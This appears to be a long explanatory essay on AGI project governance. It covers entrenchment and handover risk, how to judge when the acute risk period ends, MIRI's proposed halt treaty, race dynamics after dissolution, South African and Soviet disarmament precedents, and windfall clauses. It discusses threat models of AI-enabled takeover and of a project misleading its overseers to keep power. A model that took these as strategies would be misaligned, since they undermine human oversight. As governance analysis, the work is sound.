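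Drift is harder to resist than a coup because it has no obvious culprit and no day on which people know they must act. It can also begin long before AGI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems under different kinds of government and found that the features that help authoritarian rule don't depend on the type of regime. These include centralised personal data, gaps in oversight and too much reliance on automation, and the AI need not be advanced or even very accurate. A legislature deciding on an extension should therefore consider whether the project's reasons are good and also whether it could still close the project next time. It could test this by making hospitals and the army run without the project's AI for a week.

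### Why one failure could outweigh many successes

When a military ruler breaks his promise to leave, the country usually gets another chance at a handover. Even a successful handover does not end the risk, because the new holder must also give up power when its term ends. If each transfer has a 95% chance of success and any failure is permanent, the chance that 20 transfers in a row succeed is only about 36%.

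A project's control could also last much longer than any ordinary dictatorship. In a hypothetical set of 100 projects that refuse to hand over control, 99 lose it after eight years, about the median life of a military regime, and the other keeps it for 10,000 years. The 99 account for 792 years of unwanted rule in total, and the other accounts for more than twelve times as much.

The result depends heavily on how often refusal leads to entrenchment, which nobody can estimate well. If one refusal in a million did, that case would add less than four days to the average. MacAskill isn't confident that lock-in will happen, but thinks events within our lifetimes are fairly likely to shape the very long-term future. Hanson thinks MacAskill is far too confident about the sudden AI takeoff that a takeover would depend on.

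Even well-meaning leaders might choose to make their control permanent. If they gave up power, a fascist government might one day replace them, and Forethought notes that failing to lock in their values could therefore seem morally reckless. But fascists could reason the same way about liberals. Forethought prefers interim arrangements partly because designing a good world government is very hard, and people may do it better after more thought and with help from advanced AI.

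The recipient of a handover could become entrenched too. MacAskill has suggested that humanity may need to lock in some institutions, such as rules that keep any one country from becoming dominant, to prevent a worse lock-in later. Hanson replies that a central body strong enough to limit competition between nations could itself freeze the world's values.

Making the recipient more representative might not help. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of government by a strong leader or by the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project. These figures are a reason to limit what any recipient, however democratic, can do with the AI, although people who approve of such government in a survey wouldn't necessarily support a permanent dictatorship.

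## Deciding when the acute risk period is over

A successful project could have an honest reason for keeping its monopoly, since the next organisation to build such powerful AI might cause a global catastrophe. The acute risk period is the time during which one more organisation building such AI could cause a catastrophe. If a project promises to give up power when this period ends, outsiders need a way to tell when it has ended.

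### What has to be true

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work, reached the idea by reasoning backwards from a good long-term future. MIRI (2017) argued in a fundraising post that nobody can yet say with confidence what such a future looks like, and that people who tried to settle the question in a hurry would probably make catastrophic mistakes. It concluded that humanity needs a stable period in which to think, which can't begin until the acute risk period ends.

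In the scenario MIRI thought most likely to go well, a careful project with a lead over its rivals builds an AGI that has only the abilities it needs for a few scientific and engineering tasks. The project then uses it to develop a technology that ends the danger. MIRI explained in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* that this was a guess about how things might go well, not its plan. It has since put more hope in governments. MIRI (2024) thought it had become more possible that humanity would take on a "megaproject" to end the acute risk period.

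According to MIRI, the acute risk period is over when nobody can destroy the world by building an AGI. Researchers do not need to have solved every alignment problem by then, because they can solve the rest during the stable period.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) covers dangerous inventions of every kind, including an imagined way for anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing crimes that almost everyone opposes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation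 even at high cost to themselves. By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom describes two ways for such a danger to pass. The vulnerability can close, either because protection against the technology becomes affordable or because people lose the ability to make the technology. Or governments can stabilise the world by policing and cooperating well enough to prevent a catastrophe, even though the technology stays as dangerous as before.

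Toby Ord, another philosopher, set a higher standard in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity reaches what he calls existential security when the risk of an existential catastrophe is low and will stay low. The risk has to stay low because even 0.1% a year adds up to almost 10% over a century. Ord also counts an inescapable dystopia as an existential catastrophe.

These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same project. Suppose a project monitors every large data centre on Earth and shuts down anyone who tries to build a rival AI. By MIRI's definition, the acute risk period would be over, at least while the monitoring continued. In Bostrom's terms, the project would have stabilised the world without closing the vulnerability. By Ord's standard, humanity would still be in danger if the project might become a permanent dictatorship. A handover agreement should therefore define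 the danger as what would remain after the project gave up control. Otherwise the project could satisfy the definition by suppressing all its rivals, and the danger would return as soon as it handed over control.

### Events that could trigger the end

An agreement needs something more definite than "the danger has passed". This is how five possible triggers compare.

| Trigger | Can outsiders observe it? | Can the project manipulate it? | Might it never happen? |
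|---|---|---|---|
| Safe methods that any builder can use | Partly, if the project lets them test its AI | Yes, by withholding methods or results | Yes |
| Defences against engineered pandemics and cyberattack | Mostly, through inspections and drills | Somewhat, by citing threats it won't disclose | Yes |
| Verified limits on AI training elsewhere | Mostly, because large data centres are hard to hide | Somewhat, by alleging secret sites | Yes, and the limits could later fail |
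| A fixed date | Yes | Only by persuading someone to change it | No |
| A vote | Yes | Yes, by misleading or rewarding voters | Yes, if the project continues until a vote ends it |

Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government project to keep assessing how hard it is to align AI. Methods that reduce deception and keep working as models get larger would be an encouraging sign. Outside researchers could check such methods on smaller models, but they would need the project's cooperation to check them on its best model. Even a proven method protects people only from AI whose builders use it, and a terrorist or a careless company could ignore it.

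Defences are easier to inspect. Officials can count vaccine doses or hire hackers to attack a hospital's network, though they can only test against attacks they know about. In MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) doubt that defences will be enough. They think attack may remain much cheaper than defence for some technologies, possibly including biological weapons. Defenders might eventually secure all critical computer networks, but AI systems could become able to attack them first.

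Limits on training elsewhere are practical because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, monitor those above 10^22, and allow up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country. But according to the research they cite, better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to about a third every year. At that rate, an unmonitored run of just under 10^22 operations could match today's runs of 10^24 in a little over four years. A single invention can also bring a sudden jump. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict AI research too, and inspectors would have to check this partly through interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers.

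A fixed date or a vote would avoid these technical disputes. But as with sunset clauses, the danger may end before or after the chosen date, and the result of a vote can depend on what happens if nobody acts.

### When MIRI's proposed halt would end

The draft treaty, published in November 2025, would halt progress towards superintelligence everywhere. Its text gives the agreement "unlimited duration", and the accompanying explanation suggests conditions that might justify lifting the restrictions:

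- alignment researchers have a record of solving problems successfully for years
- experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls prevent people from misusing AI or spreading dangerous systems
- a globally monitored project exists to develop AI with due caution.

World leaders could add others, such as progress on unemployment or the concentration of power. In the 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues also quote a public statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep control of it.

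These conditions leave a lot to judgement. "Years" could mean three or thirty, and nobody has specified how many scientists make a consensus. An Executive Council would decide, and its first members would be the United States and China. The council could amend the treaty only by consensus, so either country could keep the halt in place alone. The council would hold a review conference every three years, open to all parties, but wouldn't have to accept their recommendations.

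A country could withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. It would have to surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips first. Other countries could still use force against it if it later tried to build superintelligence.

Requiring consensus to end a halt makes sense, because if the two governments disagree, nobody builds superintelligence. The same rule would be dangerous for a project that already had powerful AI, because one friendly government could keep the project in power indefinitely. The draft also has no rule for ending the globally monitored project that would follow the halt.

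Yudkowsky and Soares don't want the halt to be permanent. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that researchers would probably find much cheaper ways to build AI eventually, or somebody would evade the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares also guess that stopping progress forever would require draconian control of people's thoughts. They would prefer to use the time to make people much more intelligent through biotechnology, so that future researchers could build superintelligence safely on the first attempt. This might take decades, which is a long time to leave an AGI project in charge.

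### A rule for when to stop

A project shouldn't necessarily stay until the danger has gone, because keeping it is risky too. A simple rule compares the two risks. The project should continue for another year only while

expected fall in the danger of ending it > that year's risk of entrenchment.

The "danger of ending it" is the chance that a catastrophe follows if the project gives up control at that point. In this invented example, that chance starts at 10% and falls to 6%, 4% and then 3% over three years, while the risk of entrenchment is 1.5% a year.

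| When the project ends | Danger of ending it | Entrenchment risk so far | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| After one year | 6% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| After two years | 4% | 3% | 7% |
| After three years | 3% | 4.5% | 7.5% |

The first year reduces the danger by 4 percentage points and the second by 2, so each is worth the 1.5% risk. A third would reduce it by only 1 point, so the project should end after two years, even though the danger is still 4%. Adding the two risks slightly overstates the totals, but the exact calculation gives the same answer.

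The example treats catastrophe and entrenchment as equally bad. Someone who thought entrenchment was twice as bad as catastrophe would count its yearly risk as 3% and end the project after one year. Someone who thought it was half as bad would count the risk as 0.75% and keep the project going for at least three years. The risk of entrenchment could also grow as the AI improved. If it rose to 3% in the second year, the project should end after the first.

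Looking only one year ahead can be a mistake when progress comes in jumps. Suppose the danger would fall to 9.5% after one year and 4% after two. Under the rule, the project would end immediately, with a total risk of 10%, although waiting two years would reduce the total to 7%. Whoever applies the rule should therefore consider longer extensions too. The project could exploit this, since it can always claim that a breakthrough is two years away.

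### If the project exaggerates the danger

A project that wants to stay in power has reason to exaggerate the danger, but not every exaggeration helps it. Adding 5 points to each figure would give 15%, 11%, 9% and 8%. The yearly falls would not change, so the project should still end after two years. Doubling each figure, to 20%, 12%, 8% and 6%, would make the third year seem to reduce the danger by 2 points instead of 1, and the project would wrongly get another year.

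The most useful lie for the project would be to overstate how much the next year of work will reduce the danger. Every year, it could report a danger of 10% and predict that one more year would bring it down to 6%, and the rule would justify an extension each time. After ten years, there would be about a 14% chance that the project had become entrenched.

The people judging the project can guard against this by comparing each forecast with what happened. If the project predicted 6% last year and reports 10% now, either its work has failed or it has misled people. Either way, its next forecast deserves less trust. If the judges then expected only a quarter of the promised 4-point fall, or 1 point, they would end the project.

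They would also need their own estimate of the entrenchment risk. If they accepted a project's estimate of 0.5% a year, the third year in the original example would look worthwhile.

### Who should judge

The project knows the most about its AI but has an interest in continuing. The separate risk team that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would help, though its members would still work for the project. She also proposes that technical staff report to the project's leaders and auditors at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing, and whenever a model shows a capability on an agreed list. The same reports could go to people outside the project.

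An outside panel of experts would have less to gain from an extension. It might still be too cautious, because people would blame it if it ended the period early and a catastrophe followed, but would hardly notice one unnecessary extension. Experts on AI may also know little about entrenchment, which depends partly on who controls the army, the courts and the chip supply.

A legislature has a better claim to decide how bad entrenchment would be compared with a catastrophe, because this is a moral question as well as a technical one. But legislators in the project's home country might welcome its power over foreigners, and so might declare the danger over too late. Other states could declare it over too early, because they might lose their independence if the project stayed, and some would like to build powerful AI themselves.

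One answer is for an outside panel to estimate how much another year would reduce the danger, and for a separate group that includes other states to estimate the risk of entrenchment. The legislature could decide how much weight to give each outcome, and extend the project only if the reduction in danger then outweighed the risk of entrenchment. This would make it harder for the project to get an extension by influencing only one group.

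They would all need access to the same evidence. The MIRI draft requires the treaty's technical body to give the United States and China everything it collects, unfiltered. An AGI project's partners could demand a similar rule, but they would also need to run some of the tests themselves, because the project could choose tests that made its AI look more or less dangerous than it is.

### Should there be a latest possible date?

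An agreement could end the project when the stopping rule is met or after four years, whichever comes first. If the risk of entrenchment is 1.5% a year, the four-year limit would keep the total risk to about 6%, however well the project misled its judges. It would also give everyone a deadline for preparing a successor.

The main objection is that nobody knows how long the work will take. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a proposal for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so". Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they want governments to prepare for decades. These estimates are for building superintelligence safely, and making the world safe for other builders could take even longer.

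A known end date could also create new dangers. The project might rush risky experiments before it lost its powers, and rivals might stockpile chips and start enormous training runs the day after it did.

These objections are strongest if the project has to dissolve on the date and new builders are then free to start, and weaker if a prepared successor takes over the AI and keeps the safeguards. Suppose a handover carried a danger of 3% now and 2% in a year. Waiting would reduce the danger by only 1 percentage point, less than the 1.5% risk of entrenchment, so the handover should happen now even if dissolution ought to wait two years. A deadline for handover is therefore easier to defend than one for dissolution. The successor's own powers would also need a limit.

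### If the danger never ends

The acute risk period may have no clear end. Bostrom points out that if people retain a dangerous technology and no protection against it is possible, the world becomes permanently vulnerable. Nobody can un-invent AGI, and it might help people invent new weapons, so the danger could fall for years and then rise again. A project whose mandate lasted until the danger had gone might never have to step down.

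If ending the project carried a 10% risk of catastrophe whatever the year, waiting would achieve nothing, and the stopping rule would end the project immediately. But the rule only compares ending dates, so it ignores the option of never ending the project. If a permanent project were certain to prevent the catastrophe and certain to become entrenched, only someone who thought entrenchment less than a tenth as bad as the catastrophe would prefer to keep it.

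Governments might avoid this choice by ending the project but keeping some safeguards. Inspectors can count chips and visit laboratories without their own AGI. Inspections may not be enough against the worst inventions, since Bostrom thinks a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require far more policing and global governance than exist today. An organisation with that much power could itself become entrenched. Governments could limit the inspectors' authority to chips and AI laboratories, but they would then need other ways to deal with dangers such as engineered pandemics.

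## Whether dissolving the project would restart a race

A successful AGI project may be the only thing that keeps its rivals from building similar AI. If a government closed the project, those rivals might race to build the next system and take more risks than the project did. How likely this is depends on what the government closes and who can still enforce limits afterwards.

### What a government can close

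A government could try to eliminate the project's organisation, legal monopoly, computing sites, model weights and staff's knowledge. A new law can end the organisation and the monopoly in a day. Large data centres are easy to find, and officials can switch them off or sell or destroy their chips. Model weights are harder to eliminate because they fit on ordinary storage drives, and nobody can prove that no copy remains.

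The staff would keep their knowledge whatever a government ordered. A researcher who spent years on the project remembers which methods worked and which expensive ideas failed. A government could forbid her to share this, but it would struggle to tell whether she was using it in a new job. Even if nobody talked, outsiders would know that AGI was possible. Practical skill fades as teams scatter and people retire, which would help a ban that lasted for decades. This loss of skill would help much less if a copy of the AI could teach the same skills to new people.

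### Five ways to end the project

Suppose the project has built AGI and nobody else has. These are rough estimates of what could follow.

| What happens to the project | Who could build the next system | How soon | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government deletes the models and bans successors | A state or company that hires former staff and gets enough chips | Years, or months if someone kept a copy | Governments, without AGI to help them |
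| Competing firms divide the models and staff | Each of the firms | Months | The government that regulates them |
| Project publishes the weights | Anyone with enough chips | Months or less for the largest owners of chips | Almost nobody |
| Inspectorate takes over the models | The inspectorate, or a state that evades it | Months for the inspectorate, years for the state | The inspectorate could stop others, but perhaps nobody could stop it |
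| Project keeps only the most dangerous step | The smaller project | When its overseers allow it | Its overseers, while they can enforce their rules |

Deleting the AI would give up the most. Hospitals and companies would lose a system they relied on, and governments would have to police the ban without its help. Deletion would also reward cheating, because whoever kept the only copy would have a monopoly.

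Splitting a monopoly into competing firms may not last. To settle an antitrust case, the American telephone company AT&T gave up its local networks to seven regional companies in 1984. By 2007 mergers had reduced them to three. AI firms would also be under pressure to merge if training became very expensive. Forethought points out that a second developer has reason to enter if AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, because each developer could take half the revenue and still cover its costs. If AI earned $300 billion, two equal firms could both make a profit if each spent $100 billion on training, but only one firm could if training cost $200 billion.

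Publishing the weights would not make everyone equal, because a country with enough chips to run a million copies could do far more research than one that could run a thousand. Terrorists could also retrain the AI to remove its safeguards.

### A monopoly on one step

Developers usually build a model in two stages. In pre-training, it learns general abilities from an enormous amount of data. In post-training, they turn it into a useful assistant or agent. Forethought suggests that a central project could do only pre-training and safety testing, and would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access.

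In a more detailed version, the "Pre-Training Project", only the project could increase the computing used in pre-training. More than five companies would turn its models into products. The project could not charge the public monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying, and the companies could not race one another to pre-train larger models.

The project would still be powerful. It would do enough post-training to make AI agents for its own research, so it would keep the feedback loop that could carry it far ahead. Companies that relied on it for new models might hesitate to report its misconduct. Forethought says it has seen no plan robust enough to stop a central project from ignoring the checks on it once it has enormous power.

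The boundary between the stages may not hold either. Since 2024, developers have made much of their progress through post-training, especially by rewarding models for solving problems correctly. Companies could race on post-training instead, and foreign developers could ignore the monopoly.

### Would rivals race again?

The argument that dissolving the project would restart a race assumes that knowledge will spread, costs will fall, rivals will distrust one another, and nobody will enforce limits.

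Recent experience supports the claim about knowledge. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, first previewed four months earlier. By late 2026, no company had pulled far ahead. But today's developers can all train models and learn from one another's products. After years of a strict monopoly, outsiders would have less practice and might take much longer to catch up.

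Falling costs could make up for some of that. Suppose computing prices stay the same and better methods keep cutting the computing needed to a third every year, as MIRI's draft treaty assumes. Matching the $1 trillion training run that Forethought expects would then cost about $4 billion after five years and $17 million after ten. A ban on AI research could slow this decline. A cheap copy of an old system also wouldn't put its builder in the lead, though it could still be dangerous.

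Distrust can cause a race even when both sides would prefer to avoid one. Suppose two countries each get 10 if neither races to build a new system and 4 if both do. If only one races, it gets 6 and the other gets nothing. Each country expects to do better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Inspections could therefore prevent a race by giving each country good evidence that the other is holding back, without changing what either wants.

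Governments can do more to make the premise about enforcement false than any of the other premises. A treaty with its own inspectors and penalties can outlast the project. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, countries that break the rules lose all AI-related trade. That penalty doesn't require AGI, but it works only while the countries imposing it have something valuable to sell. After the project closed, they would also need to agree on who had broken the rules.

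If limits failed, each new builder could add to the danger. If, for illustration, each builder had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe among ten independent builders would be about 18%. The real figure could be lower, because builders learn from one another's mistakes. Forethought notes that competition can also lead developers to publish safety research, examine one another's systems and make safer products, if customers want safer products and can tell which ones are safer.

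Good defences would reduce the danger further. If the project had spent its last years developing vaccines and secure software, the world might be able to cope with a careless AGI developer. But those defences might fail against a system more capable than any the project had tested, and the winner of a new race would have such a system.

### South Africa's secret disarmament

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh, then gave them up. President F. W. de Klerk gave the order at the end of 1989, shortly after taking office. In *Hiroshima and the World*, his former chief of staff, Steward (2009), explains that the Soviet threat had faded, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and the government had decided to negotiate with the black majority. Babbage, in *White Elephants*, argues instead that the apartheid government wanted to "tie the hands" of a future government led by the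 African National Congress.

Both motives could have played a part, and giving up the bombs didn't require much sacrifice. According to a technical history from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2020), the army had little use for them and probably saw them as a liability. The government had already decided in 1985 to stop at seven. An AGI project would be much harder to give up, because its AI would be useful every day.

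South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared its uranium to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but not its former weapons programme. The agency's inspectors compared the declared stock with what the enrichment plants could have produced. In 1992 they reported "apparent discrepancies", according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. De Klerk disclosed the programme in March 1993. When the inspectors then included the uranium that had been in the bombs, the two figures for highly enriched uranium from the pilot plant agreed.

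Checking the bombs themselves was harder because staff had already taken them apart and destroyed most of the records. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, recalls that he was the only nuclear weapons engineer on the agency's staff who could do the work, and that it took about 30 days in the field. The South Africans had kept manufacturing documents for each bomb as evidence, and they gave inspectors wide access. The agency confirmed the dismantlement in August 1994, according to South African History Online. It monitored some of the old equipment until 2004 and concluded only in 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Kelley's first lesson is that nobody should destroy the evidence before inspectors can analyse it thoroughly.

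An independent auditor had watched the removal of the uranium, but not the destruction of technical documents or other parts. SIPRI reports that inspectors found bomb parts in a storeroom beside cleaning supplies, and that the staff who dismantled the programme paid little or no attention to its computers. If the staff dissolving an AGI project neglected its computers in the same way, they could leave the whole AI intact.

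Staff were also a security risk. Half the workers at one weapons site lost their jobs in 1991. *South Africa* (1994), a US Defense Intelligence Agency telegram, describes scientists facing dismissal who threatened to reveal secrets unless they received severance pay. SIPRI suggests that magnets made at another site may have helped the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network, which sold nuclear technology abroad, at a time when South African engineers needed work.

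South Africa also kept hundreds of kilograms of weapons-usable uranium, which remained under inspection. President Barack Obama twice wrote to ask President Jacob Zuma to convert it into a safer form, but Zuma did not agree, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

No race followed after South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, even though it kept the nuclear material and still had people who knew how to use it. It had no neighbour with nuclear weapons, the new government supported disarmament, and inspectors were watching for any revival of the programme. The success depended on cooperation and covered only nuclear weapons. The end of South Africa's chemical and biological programmes was not verified internationally, according to *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*.

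An AGI project could imitate the treaty and the inspections, but it would have no equivalent of the uranium accounts. Missing uranium leaves a gap between what a plant produced and what remains, whereas copying model weights leaves the original unchanged. Before anyone started deleting files, inspectors would need to secure records of every transfer and every computer that had held the weights.

### Paying Soviet weapons scientists to stay

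When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its weapons laboratories kept their experts but lost much of their funding. Vladimir Nechai, the director of one of Russia's main nuclear centres, killed himself in 1996, when his employees had gone more than five months without pay, according to PONARS Eurasia. Western governments feared that weapons experts would sell their skills to countries like Iran or North Korea.

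The United States and other donors responded by paying for civilian research. The International Science and Technology Center opened in Moscow in 1994 and gave grants to individual scientists. The US Department of Energy started a programme to find them non-military work, and then a second programme for ten Russian nuclear cities. The second programme looked for research and business opportunities, beginning in three of the cities (Government Executive, *Avoiding Armageddon*, 1999).

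The feared exodus of weapons scientists to hostile states was small. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, found that few had sold secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories, many to work as traders and handymen. Alessi and Lehman (1998), in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, credited the Moscow centre with keeping thousands of scientists at home on peaceful research. The National Research Council (1996), in *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center*, also judged that the centre had helped international security.

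It is harder to know how many would have left without the money. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* reports a survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists, about 20% of whom said they would consider working in states such as North Korea, Iran or Syria. Scientists with Western grants were less likely to say this, but those with Russian grants were not. Considering such a job is very different from taking it, and the scientists who sought Western grants may already have been less interested in working in those states. Family, patriotism and secrecy laws also gave people reasons to stay.

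Some of the money went to the wrong people. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), by the US government's auditors at GAO, examined the Energy Department's first programme. Bellona, an environmental group, reports that more than half of the 6,450 scientists in the auditors' sample claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. They received about $10 million, or 40% of what the sampled projects paid their staff. The money also helped some institutes recruit younger scientists.

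The programmes could also help preserve the weapons laboratories. According to the National Academies, most scientists with grants from the Moscow centre still worked at weapons institutes and might have spent part of their time on weapons. Russia never dissolved its nuclear weapons programme, so keeping experts at home suited its government too. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that Russia was leaving the centre's programme, after foreign donors had spent about $1 billion.

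Keeping AI researchers away from a new race could be harder. They would probably have legal offers from rich companies, and could help a foreign project without leaving home. Paying them to stay out might still be affordable, since $1 million a year for each of 5,000 former staff would cost $5 billion a year, or 0.5% of the cost of Forethought's trillion-dollar training run. They would also want interesting work, such as building defences or testing other developers' AI. But keeping them together in one laboratory would make it easier for a later government to restart the project.

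### The power to prevent and the power to rule

A body that could find every secret AI project and shut it down might prevent a new race. But if it did this with the world's best AI and its own armed force, it could also use them to rule. Several proposals try to separate the power to prevent AI development from the power to use AI.

The project could require more agreement to use the AI than to stop it, as Forethought's plan does with its shared shutdown switches and split weights. Suppose any one of nine founding governments could shut the AI down, but six had to agree to unlock it. If each had an independent 10% chance of acting badly, there would be a 61% chance that at least one wrongly shut the AI down, but less than a 0.01% chance that six wrongly unlocked it. Requiring two founders for a shutdown would cut the first figure to 23%. Mistaken shutdowns would be easier to reverse than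 a takeover, though they could be deadly if hospitals relied on the AI. Governments influence one another, so collusion is much more likely than this calculation suggests.

This arrangement controls only the AI that the founders already hold. To stop outsiders, they could let an inspectorate search for violations but leave sanctions and military force to national governments, each of which would need the others' support. This would be slower than one body acting alone, and a government might protect an ally that cheated. In South Africa, too, inspectors could report a revival of the nuclear weapons programme but would have needed governments to stop it.

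Forethought also proposes requiring the leading project to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing used for its best model. Effective computing counts better methods as well as more chips. At the rate of improvement given in MIRI's treaty, a tenfold gap equals about two years of progress in methods. The rule would limit the project's ability to dominate other developers, but it would also leave more organisations able to race and create more copies that could be stolen. It makes most sense where defences are already strong.

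Inspectors can most easily police AGI development without having AGI themselves while secret training needs huge data centres, which they can find without it. As training needs less computing power, they may need powerful AI to detect violations on ordinary computers and in research. Governments could restrict that AI to detection, but an AI that can recognise a new way to build AGI might also be able to use it. The inspectorate would then need the same outside checks as the project it replaced.

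## Windfall clauses: sharing the winner's profits

A windfall clause is a binding promise by an AI developer, made in advance, to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *The Windfall Clause*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford. A developer might accept the clause more readily than a handover because it would keep control of its organisation and its AI, but for the same reason the clause would protect outsiders much less.

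### Who pays, who receives and how much

Any organisation could sign a windfall clause, but O'Keefe and colleagues focus on companies because companies lead AI development. The company would contract with a distributor, which would receive the money and spend it for the public good. The distributor might be a fund whose experts give grants to the most effective welfare projects, a group of teams that apply AI to problems such as disease, or a "Windfall Trust" with every living person as an equal beneficiary.

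The payment depends on the company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The dollar thresholds therefore rise if AI makes the whole economy larger. O'Keefe and colleagues offer this scale as an illustration. The dollar figures are based on the International Monetary Fund's estimate of about $117 trillion for world output in 2025.

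| Profit as a share of world product | At 2025 output | Share owed on profit in this band |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $117 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $117 billion to $1.17 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.17 trillion to $11.7 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $11.7 trillion | 50% |

The bands work like those of an income tax. A company with profits of 2% of world product would owe nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% of the next 0.9%, and 20% of the remaining 1%. The total is 0.209% of world product, or about a tenth of the company's profits, which would have been about $245 billion in 2025. That is more than rich governments spend on foreign aid, but a Windfall Trust that divided it equally among 8.2 billion people could pay each of them only about $30 for the year.

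O'Keefe and colleagues found that only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, passed the 0.1% line in 2018. Apple was at about 0.06%. By 2025 technology companies had passed it too. Apple reported a profit of about $133 billion before tax in the year to September 2025, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $132 billion after tax in 2025. Under the illustrative scale, Apple would have owed 1% of the $16 billion or so above the line, roughly $160 million. No company has come close to the 20% band, which starts at almost nine times Apple's profit.

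The small early payments are meant to give the distributor practice before it has to handle enormous sums. They would also make it harder for a company, after years of paying, to claim that it never meant the contract to be binding.

### Why a company might sign

The promise costs a company little while a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of making $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If that happened, it would owe about $488 billion a year, but at a 10% annual discount rate, the promise costs it only about $650 million today. By the same calculation, the promise would cost a company with a 50% chance about $32 billion. Developers are therefore most likely to sign before any of them expects to win.

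In return, the company might find it easier to recruit researchers and might face less pressure for heavy taxes or nationalisation. Fear of such pressure led Union Minière, which had made very large profits mining the Congo's uranium for the Manhattan Project, to offer the colonial government a cheque for social welfare in 1946. The governor refused because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

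Shareholders might object to such a large gift. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that American courts judge directors' decisions by what was reasonable at the time. Similarly, a stock option can turn out to be worth billions even though it was sensible pay when the company granted it.

### How sharing profits could make a race safer

The clause might also make a disaster less likely while several companies are still competing. This argument builds on a model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In the model, each company chooses its level of safety, which is the chance, from 0 to 1, that its AI would not cause a disaster. Safety takes time, so a company's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

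Two quantities determine how much safety the winner chooses if the companies know one another's capabilities. The lead, D, is the difference in capability between the best company and the second best. Enmity, e, measures how bad a company considers a rival's victory, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The winner's safety is D/e, or 1 if D is larger than e.

For example, suppose that D is 0.4 and e is 0.8, which gives the leader a safety level of 0.5. To overtake, the second company would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.1, so victory would be worth about 0.1 to it. Defeat would also be worth 0.1, because the company would have a 50% chance of a safe world that it values at 0.2. It therefore gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second company could win with a level of almost 0.2, which it would prefer to a defeat worth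 0.12. A level above 0.5 would thus give the second company a reason to overtake.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added a windfall clause to this model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. The winner gives away a share t of the prize. Donation enmity, w, measures how much a company dislikes the money going to the chosen causes, on the same scale as e. If w is 0.4, a donated dollar is worth 60 cents to the company. The clause multiplies enmity, e, by (1 − t)/(1 − tw).

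With t at 0.5 and w at 0.4, the multiplier is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and safety rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The results for several pledges follow.

| Share pledged (t) | Safety | Winner's payoff | Loser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 0.625 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The loser gains because the world is more likely to survive and because it prefers the donations to the winner's profits. The second company therefore has less reason to cut safety to overtake the leader, so the leader can be more careful. The winner gains too, since an 80% chance of a prize worth 0.8 is better than a 50% chance of a prize worth 1. Its best pledge here is 0.625, the smallest that makes the AI completely safe.

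The scale proposed in 2020 would have much less effect. A company whose profits equal 2% of world product would give away about a tenth of them, which raises safety in this example only from 0.50 to 0.53. Even a company that earned the entire world product would owe about 47% of its profits, slightly less than the half in the main example.

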